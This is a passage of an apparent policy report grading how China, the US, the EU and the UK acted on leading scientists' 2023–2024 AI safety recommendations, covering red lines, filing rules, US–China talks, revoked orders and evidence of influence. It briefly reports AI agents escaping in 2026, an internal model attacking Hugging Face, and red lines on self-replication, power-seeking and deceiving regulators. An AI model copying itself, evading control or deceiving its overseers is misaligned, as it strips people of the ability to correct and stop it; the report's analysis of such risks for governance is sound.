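| Ditchley Park, England, 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Foundation | Register the most capable models, track incidents and require outside audits; spend a third of AI research budgets on safety; shut down systems that cross red lines |
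| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Five red lines that no AI system should cross; registration of large training runs |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute, a think tank | Emergency agreements between states; proof of safety from developers; research on verification |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and partners | Safety assurances from developers; red lines that outsiders can verify; research on systems that are safe by design |

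The Ditchley meeting ended four days before the scientists posted their preprint. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) credits the Ditchley statement to nineteen people, six of whom (Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang, Gillian Hadfield and Dawn Song) also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Yao signed the first three statements, Hinton signed the second and third, and both attended the Shanghai meeting.

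The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), comes closest to the paper's call for safety cases. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the signatories wanted developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. States could make market access depend on meeting global standards. The statement also calls on states to support AI safety institutes and prepare for emergencies.

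No government signed any of the four statements, but the Chinese state showed some favour to the last meeting. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference opened in Shanghai the day after that meeting ended. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), Premier Li Qiang gave the conference's opening remarks and called for a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible".

### Red lines in Chinese policy documents

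In July 2024, two months after the *Science* paper, a plenum of the Communist Party's Central Committee resolved to set up a system for overseeing AI safety. The commitment appears in a passage on public safety, close to a mention of biosecurity. A study guide for officials explained that China should not pursue growth at the expense of safety. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the resolution can also refer to cyberattacks and political content.

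The AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published on 9 September 2024, is more specific. Both the framework and a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024 for companies offering chatbots can be compared with the five red lines from Beijing.

| Beijing red line (March 2024) | Closest Chinese wording |
|---|---|
| AI copies or improves itself without human approval | Self-replication (both documents); self-modification (February) |
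| AI seeks power | AI acquires outside resources, seeks power and competes with people for control (September) |
| AI helps people to build weapons of mass destruction | AI makes it easier for non-experts to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (September) |
| AI carries out damaging cyberattacks by itself | AI finds and exploits software flaws to attack many targets (September) |
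| AI misleads its designers or regulators | AI that may be able to deceive humans (February) |

The framework's passage on loss of control also resembles one by Bengio and colleagues, who warned that AI systems could acquire resources and copy themselves across global networks. TC260 added the risk of AI becoming self-aware, which the scientists had left out. The Beijing signatories wanted to prohibit these behaviours, but TC260 only lists them as risks. It doesn't explain who would test for self-replication or what a developer must do if a test finds it.

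TC260 recommended keeping sensitive data about weapons out of training data and registering AI systems whose computing power or reasoning ability passes a threshold. The scientists who met at Ditchley and in Beijing had also wanted registration above a threshold. However, TC260 did not specify a threshold, and its framework does not bind companies.

The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and recommended ways for people to intervene in an emergency. A month later the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. A new article commits the state to improving ethical rules for AI and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It puts AI safety into national law for the first time, but sets no test, threshold or register for developers.

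### Filing rules and content control

China's binding rules took effect in August 2023, before the scientists' preprint appeared. They require companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. Companies have completed this process for hundreds of services. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that CAC officials were visiting companies' offices to question their models. This is a form of on-site testing, which Western governments still arrange by invitation.

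But the officials were mostly looking for problems other than extreme risks. TC260's document of February 2024 sets out how companies should test a chatbot before filing. It sorts unacceptable answers into 31 categories, such as incitement against the state, discrimination, and breach of privacy. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and when testers put a sample of 1,000 to the model, at least 900 answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

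Most Western rules lack such exact figures. But the same document only asks companies to pay attention to self-replication, deception and biological weapons, without setting questions or pass marks for them. A 90% pass mark would also make little sense for these dangers, because a model that gave a terrorist useful help once in ten attempts would be very dangerous.

The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. If the Californian company in the earlier example were Chinese, it could finish training without telling any regulator, and wouldn't have to deal with the CAC until it prepared the launch. If it kept the model for its own researchers, it would never have to file. The scientists complained in 2024 that existing rules left out systems still in research and development, and the Chinese rules don't cover internal models like the one that attacked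 Hugging Face.

Since November 2025, Chinese companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they affect critical infrastructure. These deadlines are shorter than California's fifteen days, and they apply even if no one has died. But the duty to report applies to the operator of the damaged network, so a developer whose agents broke into someone else's servers might not have to report anything.

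The authorities can also withdraw products quickly. In 2025 the CAC announced that a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 3,500 products, many for failing to file or for producing fake or indecent images. The scientists wanted governments to be able to stop a model, and Chinese officials can do this without a judge or a new law. But there is no public case of them stopping one because it could make weapons or escape control.

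### Company promises and the Chinese safety institute

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up risk management teams, have testers attack their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. The commitments resemble those American companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. They contain no capability thresholds and no promise to stop development, so they are not if-then commitments.

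The companies have published little to show that they keep these promises. None of the twelve frameworks that METR counted a year later came from a mainland Chinese company, although Zhipu had promised one at Seoul. DeepSeek published safety test results for its R1 model with an article in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. The best example came from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institution that doesn't depend on selling a chatbot. It worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, on a framework with capability thresholds, and in July 2025 it published results for several models.

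China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared at the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and its main public role is representing China in discussions with foreign institutes. It can't order a company to hand over a model. The CAC has that kind of authority but concentrates on content, so no single Chinese body has both the powers and the focus on extreme risks that the scientists wanted.

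### Talks with the United States

At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, though the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" throughout.

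The agreement came out of trade negotiations. He Lifeng, a vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had discussed AI in New York the week before. According to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, CNN had reported two days before those talks that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship in the spring because a chatbot had wrongly concluded that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. A senior analyst caught the mistake after aircraft had taken off. The commentary suggests that this led to the incident channel. The dates fit, but neither government has linked the two, and negotiators could hardly have designed a new channel in two days.

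Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be close to the scientists' agenda, though sharing methods doesn't oblige anyone to use them. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the talks should turn to what developers must do before they release a system.

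The incident channel has the same problem as California's law, in that someone must decide what counts as an incident. Huxiu reported that the two sides hadn't agreed on who would judge whether a threat is serious, and that China feared the United States would set the definition alone. As late as 17 November, public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

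Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", as Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of at least minimal limits, but when asked what these were, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026).

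Bessent went further the next day, saying both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement would matter to the scientists, who criticised governments for leaving military AI out of their rules. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains it. China's account of the meeting names no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi and Joe Biden reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the same article notes.

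The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but by early December neither government appeared to have published any result from it. Washington had tightened its chip controls on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. After ten weeks, the talks had produced an agreement to continue them and an alert channel with no published rules.

### Did the dialogues change Chinese policy?

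The dialogues may well have carried ideas into policy. Yao, Zhang and Xue took part in both the scientists' statements and Chinese policy debates. TC260 published its framework six months after the Beijing meeting, and four of the five red lines have close counterparts in it. Chinese institutions set up a safety association five months after the Venice signatories called for such bodies, and two of the association's members were institutions where Yao is a dean.

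But much of this language predates the scientists' statements. Xue's committee had written about permanent human control in 2021, and Xi has used nearly the same words since. On 18 October 2023, the day the Ditchley meeting began, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, which again calls for human control, and for tests graded by risk. TC260 listed deception, self-replication and self-modification ten days before the scientists met in Beijing. The Venice statement is dated one day before TC260's framework, so it can't have shaped that text. Chinese experts could also have found these ideas in the English-language literature on AI risk, which had discussed them for years.

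China's leaders also have reasons of their own. The filing rules protect the Party's control over information, which it valued long before autonomous AI became a concern. Abroad, AI safety gives China an argument for making rules at the United Nations instead of in Washington. When a journalist asked in September whether the new dialogue meant that China had adopted the American approach, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should remain the main channel (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many similar statements, most of them about diplomacy. The institute campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for encouraging quotations.

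State media describe the risks differently from the scientists. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on the dialogue with Washington, lists disinformation, loss of privacy, bias and malicious use as risks. It endorses human control of AI as a principle but doesn't discuss how people might lose it.

Chinese experts disagree with some of their Western colleagues about how to respond. In early December 2026, at a forum in Hong Kong, Xue said that AI had already begun to improve itself, but he preferred continuous monitoring of models to slowing down, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on China's AI strategy, recommended safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in aviation. Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI strategy and lectured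 the Politburo on AI in 2018, put development first. He would restrict only systems that can exceed their design or change their own goals, according to Sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. Such systems are the scientists' main worry, but a regulator would need good tests to identify them, and China has not made such tests compulsory.

On balance, the leaders adopted the binding rules for their own reasons, since most of the rules came before the dialogues and serve other purposes. The dialogues probably had more effect on the safety association, whose work is mostly international. It is harder to tell whether they shaped the framework's wording, because the same experts may have brought that wording to both the dialogues and the framework. Officially approving the Shanghai dialogue also helped the government look responsible, as it wanted to, though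 the approval may still have been sincere.

### Grades

| Recommendation | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Binding but narrower | The CAC has strong powers but concentrates on content; the safety association has none |
| Whistleblower protection | No action | No protection specific to AI |
| Incident reporting | Binding but narrower | Cybersecurity incidents only |
| Registration | Binding but narrower | Filing of public services, not of models in training |
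| Monitoring of training and supercomputers | No action | No duty to report training runs |
| Outside auditors | Binding but narrower | Compulsory tests before public launch, mostly of content |
| Safety cases | No action | Only the scientists' dialogues have asked for them |
| Liability | Binding but narrower | The 2023 rules make providers responsible for what their services generate |
| Licensing and powers to halt | Binding but narrower | Officials can block or suspend public services, not development |
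| If-then commitments | Voluntary | Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework; the seventeen companies set no thresholds |
| One third for safety | No action | No set share |

Six of China's eleven grades are "binding but narrower", more than the US federal government would get. These grades overstate China's action on extreme risks, since all six would fall to "proposed only" or "no action" if the table counted only rules written for those risks. The higher grades are still fair, because officials already have the staff, the filing system and the legal power to block a launch. To meet more of the scientists' requests, they would mainly have to change what they test for and start testing before a company has finished training.

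## What was withdrawn in 2025, and what survived

China's filing rules for chatbots have stayed in force since August 2023. President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's administration and its allies in Congress then tried to stop states from regulating AI, and the EU began to delay parts of its AI Act. Most of the rules that the scientists cared about survived because no one person could revoke them alone.

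### The end of Biden's order

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with many of Biden's other orders. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) opens with a general complaint about "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices", and its first examples are diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy.

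Trump gave his reasons on AI three days later in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which described the old policies as barriers to innovation and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It did not discuss whether the safety-test reports developers had been sending the government were useful. The Conference Board, a business research group, noted that Trump's team had signalled the repeal during the transition because of concerns that the order stifled innovation.

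Officials then had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Much of the work was already finished. According to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), the Biden administration had reported that agencies met their goals under the order, apart from a few deadlines in 2025. Trump could end the agencies' continuing duties, but not undo studies already published.

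The main requirement withdrawn in 2025 had obliged only a few companies to report large training runs, computing clusters and safety-test results to the US government. Some testing continued voluntarily, because OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the US AI Safety Institute that did not depend on the executive order behind the requirement. But no company is publicly known to have kept reporting its training runs or clusters to the government.

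### The Paris summit

Three weeks later, ministers and company heads met in Paris for the summit that followed those at Bletchley and Seoul. France had widened the agenda beyond safety to include investment, jobs and the environment. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

The United States and Britain had different reasons for not signing the declaration. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the declaration was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

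The declaration was not binding, so the two refusals did not directly block anything. The loss of the summit's focus on safety mattered more. Several companies published the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul, but those that missed the Paris deadline faced little pressure from the governments at the summit. In the same week, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its AI Liability Directive.

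### Congress refuses to block state laws

Republicans in Congress next tried to use Trump's tax bill to ban state AI regulation for ten years. The Senate version tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) listed Microsoft, Meta and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks among the ban's supporters.

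The opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about the ban's effect on state laws on children's safety and privacy. She agreed with Senator Ted Cruz to cut the ban to five years and exempt some laws, but then dropped the deal. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

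The Senate's vote to strike the AI moratorium left nearly 100 state AI laws in force. The senators' main arguments were not about the scientists' recommendations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. The vote still mattered for those recommendations. California passed SB 53 less than three months later, and if the moratorium had become law, the state would have had to weigh the bill against federal money.

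### The order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its main argument is that 50 different sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, in a race with America's adversaries. A president can't repeal a state law, so Trump gave federal agencies a series of tasks.

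| Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department sets up a task force to challenge state laws | 10 January 2026 | The department joined one lawsuit, in April |
| Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished in late April |
| Commerce Department bars states with such laws from some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | No guidance by 30 September |
| Federal Trade Commission explains when federal law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Draft put out for comment on 1 July |
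| White House advisers recommend a national law to Congress | No date | Published on 20 March; Congress has not enacted it |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described these as tough tasks on a tight timeline, since the agencies needed new policies that would stand up in court. The one lawsuit was over a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, which Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged on 9 April. The law firm Proskauer (2026) thought the Justice Department's intervention was the first federal attempt since the order to strike down a state AI law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted that the department's press statement didn't mention the task force, though the firm thought the order could well have prompted the intervention.

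Colorado replaced its law on 14 May, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This was the closest the order came to a victory, but Governor Jared Polis already had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, as National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) notes. The old law dealt with bias, not extreme risks, and had not yet taken effect, so companies didn't have to stop doing anything.

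The order could have affected California's and New York's frontier AI laws, which mostly require developers to disclose information. It directed the Commerce Department to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. By early December 2026, the federal government had not publicly challenged either state's law in court.

The order did not stop new state laws either. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, cites a Future of Privacy Forum count showing that legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois passed its audit requirement almost unanimously. The order may still have had some effect through informal pressure. According to Axios, the White House intervened in Republican states to change bills it disliked. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah,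 withdrew a bill in 2026 that would have required safety protocols and incident reports. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to reintroduce it.

States could also lose broadband funding because of their AI laws. About $21 billion remains in the programme, and the overdue guidance must specify which states lose access for this reason, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). New Hampshire is waiting to learn how it may use nearly $200 million, Keith (2026) reports in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. So far the delay has affected states whether or not they regulate AI.

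Industry still wants one national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The argument about conflicting rules is stronger, because a company can't easily obey two different definitions of the same product.

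Congress has moved towards letting states regulate AI. In June 2026 a House draft would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. By November Lori Trahan was rewriting its successor, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The bipartisan National Governors Association wants the federal government to handle national and international risks and the states to regulate how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. That division would protect chatbot laws better than it would protect SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk.

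### Europe postpones some duties

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, and the change became law in July 2026. The rules for systems used in decisions such as hiring and credit will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission argued that companies couldn't comply properly because the technical standards weren't ready.

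The delay helped companies that make or use such systems. They had not yet had to comply, so the delay removed no existing protection, though some probably slowed their preparations. The Act's duties on frontier developers and the AI Office's enforcement powers began on schedule, so the delay set back the scientists' recommendations only slightly.

### Which legal forms lasted

| Legal form | Who can undo it | What happened |
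|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president alone | Trump revoked Biden's after 448 days |
| Institute without a statute | The government of the day | The American and British institutes kept testing under new names |
| State law | The state's legislature, a court or Congress | California's and New York's frontier laws held; Colorado replaced its law |
| EU law | The European Parliament and member states together | The frontier duties held; the high-risk duties were late |
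| Company promise | The company | Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause in 2026 |

Passing a law doesn't guarantee that its requirements will survive. Colorado's legislators changed their law before its duties had begun, and the EU did the same with its high-risk rules. Rules are easier to change at that stage because companies haven't paid to comply and the public hasn't seen any benefit. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audits have yet to begin, so both are still vulnerable to such changes.

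Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI before they passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). In July, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress acts. Companies that help write a law have less reason to attack it, but they may also make it less demanding.

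### The partial return in 2026

The Trump administration changed direction in 2026, initially because of models that were good at hacking. Cameron links an abandoned draft order on AI safety partly to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. The order Trump signed in June invited developers to share such models early and told agencies to set up a clearinghouse where government, technology companies, and operators of power grids and hospitals could find and fix software flaws.

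The second reason was that agents had escaped that summer. Early in September Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", and on the 29th he signed the White House Accord with six companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

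The administration therefore wanted information about frontier models again, but not a legal right to it. Crowell & Moring saw the accord as a step back towards light regulation after the June order. Officials have at least resumed assessing some dangers in public. At a meeting with the companies on 3 December, they repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

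### Did the withdrawals make AI less safe?

One view is that the measures lost in 2025 were burdens that did little for safety. Biden's order made companies report their tests but gave no official the power to stop a dangerous model. Government testing continued without it, and companies kept publishing safety reports. Most of the order dealt with matters such as workers' rights and federal agencies' own use of AI, which have little to do with extreme risks. There is no well-known case in which a company's report led officials to act.

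The opposing view is that the government lost insight into AI training just as it was about to need it. In February 2025, four weeks after the revocation, xAI released Grok 3, which outside researchers estimated had taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Biden's order would have required xAI to report that run while it was under way, but after the revocation nobody had to report the larger runs that followed. The June 2026 order came more than sixteen months after the revocation and did not restore the reporting requirement, so the usual estimate of a lost year is too low.

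The case for revoking the reporting duty is weaker than the case for revoking the rest of the order. The few companies under that duty already had the information, so ending it saved them little. But it's hard to show that keeping it would have prevented any of the 2026 incidents. Officials would have known more about models' hacking skills, though not necessarily about a badly isolated test environment.

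### Did the scientists ask for lasting laws?

Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators with the authority to act swiftly and rules that companies had to obey, but did not specify whether these should come from a legislature or a president. In the United States, what survived depended on that choice. By May 2024, when the final paper came out, Trump had already promised to cancel Biden's order if he won.

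The scientists could have recommended that legislatures fix the duty in law and let an agency adjust the thresholds, as the EU did with its compute threshold. This would not have favoured any one country's system. They did have good reasons for the omission. They were writing for governments with very different constitutions, and an executive order was the only binding measure an American president could take quickly. They also wanted rules that tighten or relax as AI progresses, which are harder to write into a statute.

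The Global Call for AI Red Lines didn't fill the gap either. Its signatories wanted an international agreement, which a single government would find harder to cancel, but they didn't specify its domestic legal form.

### Withdrawn marks

| Recommendation | Whose measure | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | US federal government | Binding but narrower, withdrawn |
| Monitoring of training and supercomputers | US federal government | Binding but narrower, withdrawn |
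| Outside auditors | US federal government | Binding but narrower, withdrawn; now voluntary |
| Liability | European Union | Proposed only, withdrawn |
| If-then commitments | Developers | Voluntary; Anthropic's pledge to pause withdrawn |
| One third for safety | Developers | Voluntary, withdrawn |

Trump's revocation of a single order accounts for three of the six marks. The two marks for developers concern OpenAI's 20% pledge, which failed in 2024, and Anthropic's 2026 policy change, so neither was part of the 2025 reversal.

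This report does not mark the European high-risk duties as withdrawn because the EU postponed them but did not repeal them. It does not mark the Paris declaration because the United States and Britain never signed it. Colorado's original law is gone, but it is not marked either because it addressed discrimination, which is not among the scientists' eleven recommendations.

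## How far the scientists' statements caused the uptake

Governments and developers did a fair amount of what the scientists recommended, but they may have done much of it for other reasons. The evidence that the scientists made a difference is moderate for the British safety institute and California's SB 53, and weak for the American institute and the Seoul commitments. There is hardly any sign that the 2024 paper influenced these decisions. Scientists seem to have had more effect through the one-sentence statement of May 2023 and the advisory posts several of them held.

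### How to test for influence

Political scientists reconstruct a decision step by step, a method they call process tracing, and check each suspected cause in three ways.

- *Timing.* The cause has to come before the outcome, and early enough to affect it.
- *Traces.* It should leave evidence that would be hard to explain otherwise, such as a law that copies an unusual phrase.
- *Alternatives.* The outcome should have been less likely without it.

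A statement can't have influenced a speech given before it, but a speech given afterward is only weak evidence of influence. If an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a statement influenced a minister's speech, and 60% of comparable speeches would have come after the statement anyway, learning that the speech came after it raises the estimate only to about 63%. A quotation can be stronger evidence. If ministers quote half of the statements that influence them and a tenth of those that don't, a quotation alone would raise the estimate from 50% to 83%. Some doubt remains because politicians also quote experts to justify decisions they have already made.

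The political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that networks of like-minded experts influence policy most when politicians are unsure what to do and some of the experts hold government posts. Emanuel Adler found this pattern in arms control. He traced the reasoning behind the 1972 treaty on missile defences to American strategists who developed their theory around 1960. Some of them joined the Kennedy administration, and their theory reached Soviet experts partly through private meetings between scientists. This process took more than a decade, so it is early to judge the influence of a paper published in May 2024.

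### Citations and shared wording

In the clearest citation by a head of government, Rishi Sunak quoted the whole May 2023 statement on extinction risk while announcing Britain's AI Safety Institute (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He gave as a further reason to act that the biggest developers were themselves warning of these risks. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the same statement, so the quotation doesn't show how much of the influence came from the scientists and how much from the companies.

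Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite the 2024 paper once in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the official report that preceded SB 53. It is one of more than 140 works cited, and it supports the general point that good governance depends on understanding context. For specific recommendations they use other sources, relying on the Right to Warn letter for whistleblowers and building on a 2023 proposal from a federal advisory committee for incident reporting.

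Laws rarely cite research, so shared wording might be better evidence of influence. The scientists' preprint and the EU AI Act both mention AI systems that copy themselves, an idea unusual enough to suggest borrowing, but the Act repeats wording from the G7 countries' October 2023 code of conduct. The G7 wording is nearly the same as that of a promise companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023, three months before the preprint, to look for models that can "self-replicate".

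The phrase probably came from the people who test models. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British body that preceded the institute, reported that ARC Evals (now METR) had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on tests of "autonomous replication and adaptation". The scientists and the legislators therefore probably drew on the same research.

### The authors' official roles

Several of the 2024 paper's authors worked directly on official texts, most often Yoshua Bengio. By September 2023 he sat on the advisory board of the British taskforce, and another author, David Krueger, was helping to plan its research. On 2 November the UK government commissioned Bengio to chair a report on the state of the science, with the support of the countries at the Bletchley summit.

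The result, the International AI Safety Report, was ready in interim form for the Seoul summit in May 2024. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) announced the full version on 29 January 2025 and described a team of 96 experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Six others who co-wrote the 2024 paper contributed to the report: Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Ya-Qin Zhang and Sören Mindermann, the report's scientific lead.

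Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, considered the interim version the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks. They also noted that it covered only general-purpose AI, left out benefits, and couldn't use companies' confidential data because it relied on published sources. The British government gave Bengio full editorial control, and Ireland's representative complained that the tone was "excessively negative".

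The report summarises evidence and doesn't recommend policies. This made it easier for governments to accept, but also meant that Bengio could use it only to persuade officials that the risks deserved attention, not to promote registration, licensing or the one-third share for safety.

Bengio had more freedom in Europe, where the European Commission made him chair of the group drafting the technical risk-mitigation part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in September 2024. One of his vice-chairs was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who in 2023 had been the British technology department's only researcher on frontier AI. Bengio and the other chairs wrote the Code's safety chapter. Its rules on outside evaluators and model reports go beyond the Act and resemble the 2024 paper's recommendations.

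This is the best evidence that any author of the paper shaped an official text. It is weaker evidence that the paper itself had an effect, because the Commission had good reasons to choose Bengio without it. The AI Act had also set the Code's main subjects already, and hundreds of companies and organisations commented on the drafts.

Gillian Hadfield's influence in California also predates the statements. In 2019 she and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them, and AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. The independent verifiers in California's SB 813 and in Governor Newsom's November 2026 recommendations are a milder version of this idea.

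Hadfield's fellow advisers on those recommendations were Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman, according to Random Lengths News. None of them co-wrote the 2024 paper. California's verifiers look more like Hadfield's 2019 proposal than anything in the paper, whose auditors only examine models and don't act as private regulators. But Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 more than a year before Hadfield joined the panel, so the panel didn't originate the idea, and other groups had campaigned for it.

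### The safety institutes

The dates weaken the case that the preprint led to the British institute. Sunak announced it two days after the preprint appeared, a week before the institute's formal launch.

| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Britain announces a taskforce on foundation models; its white paper on AI calls existential risks unlikely |
| 24 April | The taskforce gets £100 million |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
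| 30 May | The one-sentence statement on extinction risk |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the Bletchley summit |
| 7 September | The taskforce names Bengio as an adviser |
| 24 October | The scientists' preprint |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the institute |
| 1–2 November | The United States announces its institute; Britain launches its own |

Sunak had also committed himself to the subject before the preprint. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported on 19 October that he wanted other countries to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm".

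The taskforce's purpose changed during the five months in which the May statement could have made a difference. The taskforce was announced in a March review of foreign and defence policy, according to Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce set to drive generative AI safety and opportunities*. In April it was meant to develop British models to rival ChatGPT, according to Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023). The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* also described the money as a way to accelerate the country's capability. By September its stated mission was to evaluate risks at the frontier, and one of its partners was the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the May statement.

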